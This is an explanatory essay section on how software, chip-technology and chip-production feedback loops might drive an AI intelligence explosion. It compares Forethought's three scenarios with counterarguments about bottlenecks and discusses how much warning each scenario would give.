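### How much room each loop has

Forethought estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude (13 in the essay's summary), chip technology by a further 6, and chip production by 5 with the energy available on Earth. The software figure assumes the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train. A person uses about 10²⁴ to learn, so software could improve by 5 orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as people do. Forethought guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that another 7 are possible.

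| Loops running | Chance that progress accelerates | Total room (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | 12 |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% | 18 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | about 90% | 23, or 32 with all the sun's energy |

If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently, software has room to improve by about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chip technology would add about two more jumps, and increased chip production would add between two and five. The two hardware loops would supply about half of the total gain, although they might contribute almost nothing in the first year.

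These estimates are very rough and leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. In Forethought's later simulation, the chance for software was closer to 60%. Forethought also doesn't treat the chances as independent. It gives software a 50% chance of accelerating by itself and chip technology 65%. If these were independent, the chance that at least one accelerates would be 82.5%, but Forethought puts it at 75%. Presumably it thinks that if ideas run out quickly in one field, they are likely to run out quickly in the other.

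### A fast loop that runs out

Suppose that software doubles in efficiency every three months until it is about a thousand times as efficient, when it can improve no further, while chips become four times as efficient in each three-year round. The table compares this case with one in which better AI shortens every chip round after the first to one year.

| Month | Software efficiency | Effective compute if chip rounds always take 3 years | Effective compute if later chip rounds take 1 year |
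|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 30 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 36 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 72 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 262,144 |
| 108 | 1,024 | 65,536 | about 17 million |
| 144 | 1,024 | 262,144 | about 1.1 billion |

Software reaches its limit in month 30, before the first new chips arrive, and all later progress comes from chips. If chips can improve a millionfold, they reach that limit in 12 years with the shorter rounds and in 30 years without them. By month 144, effective compute is 4,096 times what it would be without the shorter rounds, a larger factor than software's own thousandfold gain.

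The result would be very different if software had 12 orders of magnitude of room to improve. Software would then keep doubling for ten years, while chips, improving in three-year rounds, would add only a factor of 64.

The example leaves out the effects of hardware on software. New chips would give software researchers more computing power for experiments, which might restart software progress. Forethought also expects progress in some technologies to speed up only after robots have built more experimental equipment.

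One-year chip rounds are already close to the minimum with present factories, so better designers can't shorten them much unless manufacturing also speeds up.

Forethought adds that a loop can move faster than its slowest part, because some of the slowest parts, such as basic materials science, contribute only a little to progress. Chips can improve for years without a new material. But this argument doesn't apply to wafer processing, because every new chip has to go through it.

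### Three scenarios

Forethought describes three ways in which the loops might combine, which differ mainly in how far software gets by itself.

In the *gradual* scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to make progress accelerate. Progress accelerates only once machines also build the factories. Because factories take so long to build, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. It still eventually reaches doubling times of months or less, because the physical limits are so far away.

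The *bumpy* scenario begins with a rapid software explosion that slows down after about three orders of magnitude, as in the example. The hardware loops take over later, starting somewhat slowly and eventually becoming extremely fast.

The *rapid* scenario assumes that software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI greatly shortens the hardware cycles, so the hardware loops are already fast when software progress begins to level off, and overall progress does not noticeably slow during the transition.

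According to Forethought, the gradual and bumpy scenarios have received little strategic thought, even though in both, AI far beyond human level arrives only after long delays and a large expansion of industry.

### Feedback between fields of research

Two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together if each reinforces the other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models this in an economy where research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined technological and economic feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

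Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition with elasticities, which measure how much a 1% rise in one quantity, such as software efficiency, speeds up additions to another, such as the stock of chips. The elasticities for every pair of quantities form a matrix, and progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the links, exceeds 1.

With only two fields, the condition is simple. Let *a* be the effect of better software on further software progress and *d* the effect of better chips on further chip progress. If both are below 1, neither field accelerates by itself. If *b* and *c* are the effects of each field on the other, the two accelerate together when

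*b* × *c* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

For example, if *a* is 0.8, *d* is 0.7, and *b* and *c* are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.06, so progress accelerates. If better software helped chip research but better chips did nothing for software, the left side would be zero, so progress would not accelerate no matter how much software helped chip research.

Economic feedback could make up for a weak software loop in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the software loop's strength at 9% per index point, about 60% of the 15% threshold. In their model, investing AI's earnings in chips and data could supply the other 40%. They left this out of their calculation, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

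Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change this as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough.

The simulation is good evidence that a little automation outside software can matter a great deal, but its six-year figure is less reliable. Growth models of this kind normally assume that an improvement in one sector helps the others immediately. But a round of chip design now takes about three years, so only two rounds would fit into six years.

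### Whether the slowest loops set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the slow loops govern the progress that matters. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an account of their argument that they reviewed in draft, divides each advance into four stages: someone invents a method, a company turns it into a product, people start to use the product, and organisations and laws adapt to it. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, illustrates the first three stages with language models, an AI code editor, and individuals who use the editor to make simple apps.

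The later stages produce the experience that the next invention needs, so each invention has to wait for the previous one to spread. For example, a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same difficulty when AI moves beyond existing human knowledge, because testing drugs or economic policies means experimenting on people. They think society probably won't allow such experiments to expand rapidly, and shouldn't.

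In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the AI. They therefore don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. They concede in a footnote, however, that they are more likely to be wrong about AI in general if self-improvement succeeds.

The argument is weaker for AI research, because a laboratory does not have to sell a new model before using it to develop the next one. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI might become superhuman at improving algorithms while a lack of data held it back in most other practical work. The software loop would then accelerate, possibly without faster economic growth.

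Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI is close to running the software loop by itself, and they helped test this in 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave leading AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the main questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that two papers are a small sample and that the judges, who knew an AI had written the work, may have preferred their own approach. Even so, the test suggests that research judgement was still a bottleneck. But METR found in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so the loop can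 speed up considerably while people still make many of the decisions.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would dramatically raise economic growth on its own, whereas automating research might not. On this view, the slow physical loop matters more for the economy. Their conclusion is compatible with the six-year simulation, which Korinek co-authored, because that simulation includes some automation outside software.

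Another bottleneck is the limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard models underestimate this limit. If so, millions of extra AI researchers would shorten the cycles less than those models predict. According to the article, automated research would probably still produce a technological explosion.

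Second Thoughts suggests two reasons why AI might spread faster than earlier technologies. A flexible enough AI could fit into existing jobs, so companies wouldn't have to reorganise around it, and companies or countries that adopted it early could outcompete cautious ones. Neither effect would make chip factories quicker to build.

### How much warning each scenario would give

In the gradual scenario, people would have years of warning, because they would see new factories, power plants and robots long before progress became extremely fast. Many countries would have to take part, since progress would depend on much of the world's industry and on the chip supply chain, which runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Each participating country would have some power to slow progress down.

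In the bumpy scenario, the first burst would need only existing chips and might come with little warning. Forethought thinks it would most likely happen in the United States, perhaps within a single company. A pause of months or years could follow while the hardware loops got going. Governments could use the pause to study the new systems and prepare, or they could mistake it for the end of the explosion.

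The rapid scenario has no such pause, so almost all the warning would have to come before the software explosion began. Warning signs might include shorter generation times inside the laboratories or a rising share of research done by AI, but outsiders can see these only if the laboratories report them.

Human institutions wouldn't speed up at the same rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a thought experiment in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Rules also impose some delays. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. If software improved by six orders of magnitude in six months, effective compute would roughly triple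 in those 15 days.
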